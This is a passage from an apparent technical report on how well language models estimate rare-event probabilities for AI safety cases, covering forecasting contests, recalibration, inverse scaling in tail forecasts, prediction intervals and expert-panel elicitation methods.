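Models also have trouble converting numbers into words. In Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil's *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4, chose among seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" to describe simulated forecasts. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again. But they sometimes described a higher probability with a phrase they otherwise used for lower ones, and their accuracy varied with the subject, such as flooding, cancer or gambling. Giving the models the exact probability reduced the influence of the subject but did not solve the problem.

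The lowest probability in that experiment was 5%, and everyday language has few ways to distinguish risks far below that. "Very unlikely" could describe both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Aviation regulators avoid this ambiguity by giving a numerical definition of "extremely improbable", the term they use for the limit on catastrophic failures. A safety case that uses such phrases needs similar definitions, and a developer should ask a model for a number rather than a phrase.

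### From vignettes to real assessments

Vignettes are useful for exposing unreliable estimates, even when the true probability is unknown. If the evidence stays the same but the estimate changes with the order of the questions, something other than the evidence is affecting it. Developers can run such checks on the actual questions in a safety case, including those about risks of 1 in a billion. They can ask for the estimate as a percentage and as odds, ask for the probability that the failure will not happen, and compare the estimate for the whole with the sum of the estimates for its parts. Structured panels of simulated experts are meant to build some of these safeguards into the procedure.

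Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A model that answered "1 in a million" to every question about failure and "999,999 in a million" to every question about its opposite would pass the negation test without using any information about the system. Vignettes also supply the facts that a real assessor has to find, such as the base rate and the relevant causes, and their "rare" events often have probabilities near 10%. Models' training data may include the classic problems and their solutions, which is why Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles.

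Many of the models in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, are well behind current systems, so their results are weak evidence of how often a new model would make the same mistakes. Textbook calculations are probably now the smallest problem. Gemini's correct answers on beliefs rose from two to ten between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning brought models' choices close to the rational standard.

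Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. Jhang's tests included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all three gave less weight to a fact when it was introduced with "someone said". Better arithmetic may not help much with finding missing causes or choosing a reference class, because these tasks require knowing what could go wrong with a particular system and which past cases resemble it.

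## Language models in forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, a language model answers questions before anyone knows the outcome. It has to find the relevant facts, choose a reference class and state a probability, so a contest tests skills that a vignette leaves out. As of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people in the leading contests. But most contest questions concern events far more likely than the failures in a safety case.

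The AI entrants are usually bots, programs that search for news, put a question to one or more language models and combine the answers.

### Two contests at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus holds a Cup each season, its most popular tournament for human forecasters. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). An AI won the Cup for the first time in the summer 2026 season (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

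One win is only modest evidence of skill, because a season has about fifty questions (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) and luck can decide the top places. Many entrants also skip most of the questions, and only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup forecast on more than three quarters of them. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen. He also reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, which is harder to attribute to luck than a single win.

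Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which the best bots face ten professional forecasters, or Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

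The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the Pros gave to it. If the bots said 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
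| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. The summer result is therefore a statistical tie, though it does not prove equal skill. In spring, the 95% interval still included zero, running from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros took the top four places in summer, down from the top nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

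### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which reported on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

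The published score is an index based on the Brier score, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Someone who gave 68.9% to the correct answer on every question would also score 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

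The claim of parity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), nor did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's had since become the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. Because the margins of error overlapped, the institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

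Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have answered newer questions. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, whereas superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also points out that Metaculus's Pros had won every season by a large margin, but this no longer holds after the two seasons of 2026.

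The type of question matters for a safety case. An AI system can quickly look up a data series and calculate how often it has moved by a given amount. Estimating how often a familiar pump fails is a similar task. No data series records how often a new kind of agent causes a catastrophe, so market questions are the closer comparison. Some of those are also easy to answer from records, such as one Good Judgment cites on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July recorded.

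### Market prices as inputs

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 36%. An entrant can score well by submitting that probability.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, puts the score for copying the displayed price at 70.9 on market questions in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested on their own, which is fair because other people had already singled them out.

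The institute also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly. These models do not search the news, so specialised bots' scores would probably fall less without the price.

GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. This does not prove copying, since a model could reach a similar probability from the same news. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But a Financial Times test, which Good Judgment summarises, also suggests copying. An AI system matched the market on American interest rate decisions without beating it, and it explained one forecast by saying it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

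A developer who asks a model how likely an agent is to cause a catastrophe has no market price to give it. FutureEval is a better guide to this situation because its bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, although they may still find market prices for some questions elsewhere.

### Leaked answers in backtests

Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests, which test a model on events that have already happened. The answer can leak in through the model's training data or a misdated search result. Metaculus (2026), reviewing this work, describes a system called AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Metaculus does not regard such scores as proof of parity, and cites work showing that models told to ignore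 what they have learned fail to do so.

Leakage could make backtests especially misleading for small probabilities. A model that has seen that an event did not happen can safely give it a probability of 0.1%, and a backtest would score that as a good extreme forecast. FutureEval and ForecastBench largely avoid this problem by using questions about future events.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Early bots tended to avoid extreme values. Metaculus found that in the last quarter of 2024, the Pros gave higher probabilities than the bots to events that happened, and lower ones to events that didn't. Yet the top bot was well calibrated, so its moderate probabilities may have been appropriate given its limited knowledge. In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models still trailed Metaculus's top human forecasters.

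Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets, gives some evidence that stronger models are better at forecasting extreme probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport. The stronger model did much better than the weaker one on forecasts below 10% and above 90%. However, all the models saw the market prices, so part of this advantage may come from making better use of a price that was already extreme. The models also took in new information more slowly than the markets as events neared resolution, when prices usually move towards 0 or 1. Because the results group together all forecasts below 10%, they cannot show whether a model can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000.

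Current systems can give extreme probabilities. Bot makers told Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast. De Neufville also finds AI forecasters too confident at times. Many developers therefore set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts. In autumn 2025, 38% of all prize winners and 47% of the top 15 did so.

Setting a minimum forecast of 1% makes sense under a logarithmic score. If an event does not happen, a bot that forecast 1 in 10,000 scores only about one point more than a bot that forecast 1%. If the event does happen, it scores about 460 points less. The lower forecast therefore improves the bot's expected score only if such events happen less than about once in 460 questions. The minimum also makes the bot useless for estimating rare failures, because a forecast of 1% may stand for any probability from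 zero to 1%.

Instructions can also keep forecasts away from the extremes. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. It also asks them for a percentage from 0 to 100, which may lead them to round to whole numbers. A developer who wants to use a contest bot in a safety case should first find out whether the bot caps or rounds its forecasts, and ask for the forecast before any capping or rounding.

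### Recalibration and extremizing

Recalibration means adjusting a forecaster's probabilities to match how often past events at each level came true. The usual method for bots, Platt scaling, works with log odds. If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one,

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The analyst chooses a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. When a is zero and b is greater than 1, every forecast moves away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. This helps if a model's forecasts are too close to 50%. It can also help with averaged forecasts, because the average is often too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence.

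Platt scaling has slightly improved language models' forecasts. Metaculus found that it improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Phan and colleagues found that it improved a model's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. This beat the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

Suppose an analyst fits the correction to forecasts between 5% and 95% and cannot tell whether b should be 1.2 or 1.5. The choice makes a moderate difference within that range and a very large one far outside it.

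| Stated probability | Corrected with b = 1.2 | Corrected with b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 32 million |

In log odds, 1 in 100,000 is about four times as far from 50% as 5% is. The correction assumes a linear relationship over that whole distance, without data to show that it holds.

There is good reason to expect that calibration on contest questions does not carry over to very small probabilities, where a forecaster's rate of blunders can matter more than its conclusions about the event. For example, a bot might be perfectly calibrated except that it misreads one question in 200, and the event in a misread question has an even chance of happening. Events it calls 5% likely would then happen 5.2% of the time, and detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of questions. Events it calls 1 in 100,000 would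 happen about once in 400 times, which is 250 times as often as it estimated. Extremizing, which moves estimates closer to 0 or 1, would lower the stated probability further without making the events any rarer.

### How many forecasts below 1% have resolved

The contests provide few outcomes for checking very small probabilities. In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, bots and Pros shared only 63 yes-or-no questions. Even if a team had called all 63 events extremely unlikely and none had happened, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 5% on their true frequency.

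ForecastBench has more data. Dominus analysed 3,175 resolved market questions for which both the displayed price and the later one were known. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 1, which suggests roughly 1,600 of the 3,175. The breakdown doesn't show how many were below 1%. Even if all 1,600 had a forecast below 1% or above 99%, and every forecast was right, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 530. The superforecasters' record covers only 57 resolved market questions.

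Prophet Arena's total looks much larger because each event can contain many markets. A question about who will win a championship has a separate market for every team, and all but one of them resolve to "no". The 1,367 events contain 72,136 markets, or about 53 each. Many of these markets probably had prices below 1%, but markets within an event depend on one another. If one favourite wins, dozens of forecasts about the other teams are correct together. Even if all 72,136 forecasts had been independent and below 1%, and every market had resolved to "no", the bound would be only about 1 in 24,000.

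The agent's target of 1 in 10 billion per task is about 400,000 times lower than 1 in 24,000, a rate at which the agent would cause about 42 catastrophes a year. A contest record therefore cannot support a model's estimate of the agent's failure rate, however well the model ranks. It is better evidence for other probabilities in the safety case, such as a 20% chance that criminals will publish a way around the agent's monitor within a year, because contests have tested forecasts of that size on many questions.

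AI estimates of conditional probabilities need more caution, even when the probabilities are moderate. Event trees use such probabilities, for example the chance that an operator misses a failure if the monitor also misses it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

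The second is the progress of AI itself, which a safety case may depend on if it assumes that attackers will not soon have better models. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress, but Alexander describes them doing so every year, and participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated it.

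## Tests that score the extremes of a forecast

Most contest questions are about whether something will happen. A safety case may also need estimates of how much harm to expect in an ordinary year and in a very bad one, which requires a forecast of the whole range of outcomes. Tests of such forecasts have produced results that did not show up with yes-or-no questions, including one in which more capable language models did worse.

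### Quantiles, pinball loss and CRPS

A forecaster can describe a range of outcomes with a few quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. For example, the outcome should fall below the 90th percentile nine times in ten. Researchers commonly ask for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

The pinball loss scores each quantile separately. If the forecaster states the value q for the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and the outcome is y, the loss is

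τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At the 90th percentile, a forecast one unit too low receives a loss of 0.9, and a forecast one unit too high receives a loss of 0.1. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by naming the value that the outcome will exceed one time in ten. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses the loss at the 95th percentile because planners who must house new arrivals suffer more from a forecast that is too low than from one that is too high.

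The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution, and lower scores are better. It is the sum, over every possible value x, of the Brier score for the forecast probability that the number will exceed x. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles, so researchers can approximate it from a few quantiles.

Suppose two models forecast next year's number of harmful actions by the agent that does a million tasks a year. Their forecasts differ only at the 90th percentile. The agent then takes 90 harmful actions.

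| Percentile | Forecast A | Forecast B | Pinball loss for A | Pinball loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 50 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 25th | 80 | 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50th | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 75th | 150 | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| 90th | 200 | 2,000 | 11 | 191 |
| Average | | | 7.5 | 43.5 |

Both forecasts give a 50% chance of more than 100 harmful actions, so each has a Brier score of 0.25 at that threshold. B's average pinball loss is nearly six times A's. But if the agent had taken 1,500 harmful actions, A's average loss would have been 677 and B's 453. If the actual count and 1,500 were the only possible outcomes, B would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of 1,500 was above about 14%.

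### Simulated worlds

Real disasters are too rare for researchers to score many forecasts of them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) instead uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. The researchers pause each game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with maps and the history of each civilisation. The game then continues to turn 270. Forecasters answer questions about points 30 to 210 turns ahead, such as how much gold a civilisation will hold, and the researchers can score the answers immediately.

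The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 that models answer with five quantiles, drawn from 11 worlds. Models also answer questions about facts already in the report. Lee and colleagues examined nine models closely and found almost no mistakes on these questions, so the models' forecasting errors do not come from misreading. The nine models still forecast poorly at long range. At 210 turns, their average Brier score was 0.264, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

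Human forecasters do not yet provide a useful baseline. In a pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 of the numerical questions. Their combined forecast scored 0.154 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the available answers.

In a companion study from May 2026, the same three researchers compared 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by forecast accuracy and by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

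| Test | Score | Rank correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds, yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Game worlds, six quantities, 210 turns ahead | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Game worlds, four quantities that often collapse | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts of those four quantities, scored at one threshold | Brier | +0.50 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.57 |
| Linear growth followed by a permanent drop | CRPS | +0.70 |
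| COVID-19 in various countries | CRPS | −0.49 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.40 |

Researchers call a negative correlation of this kind inverse scaling. The two rows on a civilisation's gold, territory, population and number of cities are the most informative, because they score identical forecasts. All four quantities can fall sharply. Gold, for instance, dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds. The more capable models seemed to forecast these quantities better by the Brier score but worse by the CRPS. A developer who chose a model from a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions would not have seen the worse CRPS results.

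Gold contributes much of the result, but not all of it. At 210 turns, the correlation for the four quantities that often collapse is −0.50. Without gold, it weakens to −0.26 and is no longer statistically significant. More capable models tended to be better at forecasting the number of technologies, which can never fall in the game.

### Exponential growth and the 90th percentile

The game has too many moving parts to isolate a cause, so the researchers also simulated epidemics. Each day, the number of new infections was

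β × S × I / N

where S is the number of people still susceptible, I the number infected, N the population and β the rate of transmission. Cases grow almost exponentially at first, then slow as susceptible people run out. In each simulation, an intervention also cut transmission by 30% to 70% at some point. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers without being told what they were, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

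Suppose daily cases stand at 100 and have doubled every ten days. If they kept doubling for 210 days, they would reach about 210 million a day, although the largest simulated population was one million. A model that detects the growth and sets its 90th percentile at 210 million has a pinball loss of about 21 million if the epidemic has ended by then. A cruder forecaster that set the 90th percentile at 1,000 would have a loss of 100. A model that is better at detecting exponential growth can therefore have a larger loss.

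The control series instead grew linearly and then dropped. More capable models made better forecasts in this control, whether the drop was permanent or temporary, so a sudden break is not enough to cause the error. The researchers did not test fast growth that never breaks, where a high 90th percentile would presumably have been right.

The 10th percentile hardly changed with capability, while the 90th rose. The extra error of the more capable models was therefore an overestimate of the upper tail, which differs from simple tail neglect. Some models generated reasoning that mentioned that the growth might reverse, then rejected the possibility.

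Outcomes exceeded the models' stated 90th percentiles too often. For the four quantities that often collapse, only 61% of outcomes at 210 turns fell below the 90th percentile, and for measles at 16 weeks only 21% did, when 90% should have in both cases. The more capable models came closer to 90% on both tests, but their CRPS was worse because, when they overshot, they overshot by enormous amounts.

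Whether this makes the more capable models worse for a safety case depends on the use. An assessor who wants a limit that harm will seldom exceed should, on this evidence, prefer them, since they understated the upper limit less often. An assessor who wants the expected loss, or a ranking of risks by size, would get absurd numbers from them. The CRPS also counts errors in the original units, so an error of 210 million outweighs thousands of errors of a few hundred. On a logarithmic scale, the same overshoot would matter far less. The researchers reply that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure. That is fair for epidemics, where a forecast determines how many hospital beds to prepare.

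At the low end of the distribution, the models gave far too little weight to large falls in a civilisation's gold, although falls of more than 40% from the peak happened in nearly every world. Lee and colleagues report that in forecasts made 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes for gold were below the model's 10th percentile.

### Replications and the effect of training

The researchers also found inverse scaling in real data on COVID-19 (60 series), American house prices (19 cities) and hyperinflation (12 episodes), but not influenza, though the strength of the evidence varies. For the first three, they chose periods in which rapid growth had already broken, so the results can show that the error occurs but not how often a forecaster would encounter it.

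The measles data are better evidence because the researchers didn't select for severity. They used all 1,339 suitable series from American states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, covering 35 seasons. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20. The Brier score gave the opposite result at all nine thresholds they tried. But the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of models, and the measles correlation at 16 weeks weakens to −0.20 without the three models from the French company Mistral. The game result is more robust because the correlation stayed negative whichever provider they removed, and strengthened to −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families.

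Models from different companies differ in more than capability, so these comparisons cannot isolate its effect. The researchers therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: a base model and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model is trained only to predict text, and post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Each version continued each of 100 epidemic series ten times, as a plain list of numbers. The table gives the results for forecasts 210 days ahead.

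| Llama 3.1 | Median CRPS, base model | Median CRPS after post-training | Series on which post-training raised the CRPS at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Increasing model size and adding post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worst. No forecast on the linear series became ten times worse. Post-training includes several steps, and the experiment cannot show which one was responsible. The experiment also had the models continue a sequence rather than state percentiles, so it supports the main result but does not exactly replicate it.

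Longer reasoning does not appear to solve the problem. Among the 11 models that reasoned at length before answering the game questions, the correlation was −0.56, which was not statistically significant with so few models. Turning on extended reasoning for three leading models barely changed their long-range measles forecasts.

Telling the models what the numbers measured largely removed the inverse scaling for COVID-19 cases and weakened it for measles, house prices and the simulated epidemics, but it persisted for hyperinflation. Yet when four models were asked directly what was happening in each country's economy at the time, they correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Knowing about the crisis did not lead to sensible percentiles. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will use what it knows about past accidents when it estimates the chance of the next one. The developer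 should ask it to write down how similar episodes ended before it gives any numbers, although whether this helps was not tested here.

The models in this study are well behind those of late 2026, and ForecastBench-Sim comes from the same researchers, so it is not an independent replication. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is now using Freeciv to study conditional and causal forecasts. Freeciv suits this because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. In early trials, they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold or a republican government, and all nine models moved their forecasts closer to the new outcome when told of the change.

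### Prediction intervals

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The 1,000 questions came from news articles and covered quantities such as the year's silver shortage or the death toll of an air crash. The models could search a fixed collection of older articles.

Every model's intervals were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of the true values inside its intervals, but it still missed about twice as often as it should have. Grok 4 followed with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

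A model could reach 90% by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used an interval score. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each miss:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value lies outside

Here α is the permitted share of misses. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the score penalizes each unit of distance outside the interval as much as 20 units of width. They applied the score to logarithms, which prevents a few questions with huge answers from dominating the average. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 despite slightly lower coverage, because it placed its intervals more precisely.

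Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. This agrees with the game and measles results, where more capable models' 90th percentiles were also closer to the correct frequency. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at a medium reasoning setting. The models also gave wider intervals on questions where their central guesses were further off.

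Coverage of a 90% interval tests catastrophe estimates only indirectly. It counts outcomes above and below the interval together, so a model could reach 90% coverage even if every miss were on the dangerous side.

### Value at risk

Banks routinely estimate a more extreme quantile, the 1% value at risk, which is the loss that an investment should exceed on only one day in a hundred. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate it for nine market indices. Each model received recent daily returns as strings of digits and generated 1,024 possible returns for the next day. The estimate was the 1% quantile of that sample.

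With 30 days of history, losses exceeded GPT-3.5's estimate on 0.5% to 1.5% of days, close to the target. Across all indices and lengths of history, losses exceeded the estimates from GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 5.4% to 10.9% of days. The rate for standard statistical methods was mostly below 2%. The newer models understated large losses, the opposite of what happened at the upper end of the epidemic forecasts.

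GPT-3.5 succeeded even though its average error in forecasting returns was about four times that of the newer models. Pele and colleagues attribute its success to a bias towards losses. A bias like this can lead a forecaster to pass a test at one quantile by accident. With 150 days of history, GPT-3.5's bias was so strong that losses almost never exceeded its estimate.

The temperature setting, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words or digits, also affected the newer models' tails. Most of the experiment used a temperature of 0.7. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 1 for one cryptocurrency index, the share of days on which losses exceeded GPT-4's estimate fell from 16.4% to 4.6%. Anyone who estimates a tail from repeated samples should therefore report the temperature, because a low one removes many of the extreme values. All three models are now old, so these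 percentages don't show how current systems perform.

Another approach uses a model to invent a crisis and conventional software to calculate the losses. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and a Llama model, and concluded that the pipeline "shifts the mean, not the tail". A severe scenario can worsen the average outcome without showing how likely even worse outcomes are. Such scenarios may help reviewers of a safety case find missing causes of failure, but they do not supply the probability of failure.

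### Beyond the 90th percentile

A 90th percentile is exceeded one time in ten, and a 1% value at risk one time in a hundred. Both are far from a one-in-a-million event, so extrapolating from them to such an event depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 100 harmful actions a year and a 90th percentile of 200. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve, can match both percentiles exactly, and so can a Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly. The level with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded is about 1,300 under the lognormal and about 28,000 under the Pareto.

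A forecasting model may not return the extreme percentile a user requests. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a model, trained on numerical series rather than text, that learned only the 10th to 90th percentiles. When a user requests the 1st percentile, the software returns the 10th. In tests, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 1% level and 89.3% below the supposed 99% level. A user who did not know this could mistake a one-in-ten event for a one-in-a-hundred event.

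Statisticians have a specific standard for extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, require two things as the threshold t becomes very high. First, outcomes must exceed t as often as the forecasts imply:

actual probability of exceeding t / average stated probability of exceeding t → 1

The forecasts must also be right about how far outcomes exceed the threshold t when they pass it. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance each day that losses will exceed $5 million, and they do so on 100 days out of 10,000. The forecast frequency is correct, but the model still fails if it forecast an average of $6 million for those losses and they average $50 million. Counting the days on which losses exceed the value at risk, here $5 million, checks only the frequency.

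A forecaster can pass a standard calibration check and still fail a test of its extreme forecasts. The standard check measures whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast percentiles, and extreme outcomes are too few to affect the result much. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and they show that combining several rules does not help. For example, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores, and the Brier penalty for misjudging a very small probability is close to zero.

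Developers can train forecasting models to improve their calibration at the extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the score that the model learns to minimise. This method needs data on extreme outcomes. Weather services have long rainfall records, but a developer of a new AI agent has no comparable record of catastrophes.

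Lee and colleagues propose testing forecasts directly in simulation, by replaying the same starting position many times with different random events and comparing each forecast with how often the predicted event occurs. In a million replays, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would happen about 100 times, enough to show whether a language model's estimate was too low by a factor of two. They have not yet run this test. A good result would apply first to a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, whereas people who attack a real agent change their methods when the agent changes.

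## Language models as simulated expert panels

Nobody can check a forecast of a one-in-a-million failure within a reasonable time, so risk analysts try to make expert estimates more trustworthy by defining the quantity precisely, giving every expert the same evidence and combining the answers by a fixed rule. Risk models often rely on expert judgement. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) cites a review of 69 environmental risk models, of which 18 took their numbers from expert judgement alone and another 41 combined it with data. Researchers now use the same procedures with language models in place of the experts.

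### How human panels work

The Delphi method keeps experts apart and anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person, but this also means they cannot ask one another what a question means. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers with one another and a facilitator, and then revise their estimates in private. The facilitator combines only the revised estimates.

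For each quantity, an expert in an IDEA study gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. People asked for a 90% confidence range usually make it too narrow. In IDEA, experts choose the range first and then state their confidence in it, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

Neither procedure checks whether an expert is any good. Roger Cooke's classical model does, with test questions from the expert's own field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each one, the expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst measures how far the observed shares s depart from the expected shares p over N questions:

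D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy of at least D by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, and experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. With perfect calibration, the true answers would fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four bands. For the first expert they fall 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a score of 0.62. The second expert's ranges are much too narrow, so the true answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives a score of 0.00014. Before any adjustment for informativeness, the first expert gets about 4,500 times as much weight. Cooke's method therefore gives overconfident experts very little influence. But it tests experts at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and 20 questions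 provide almost no evidence of how well they judge one-in-a-million events.

### Putting a language model in the experts' place

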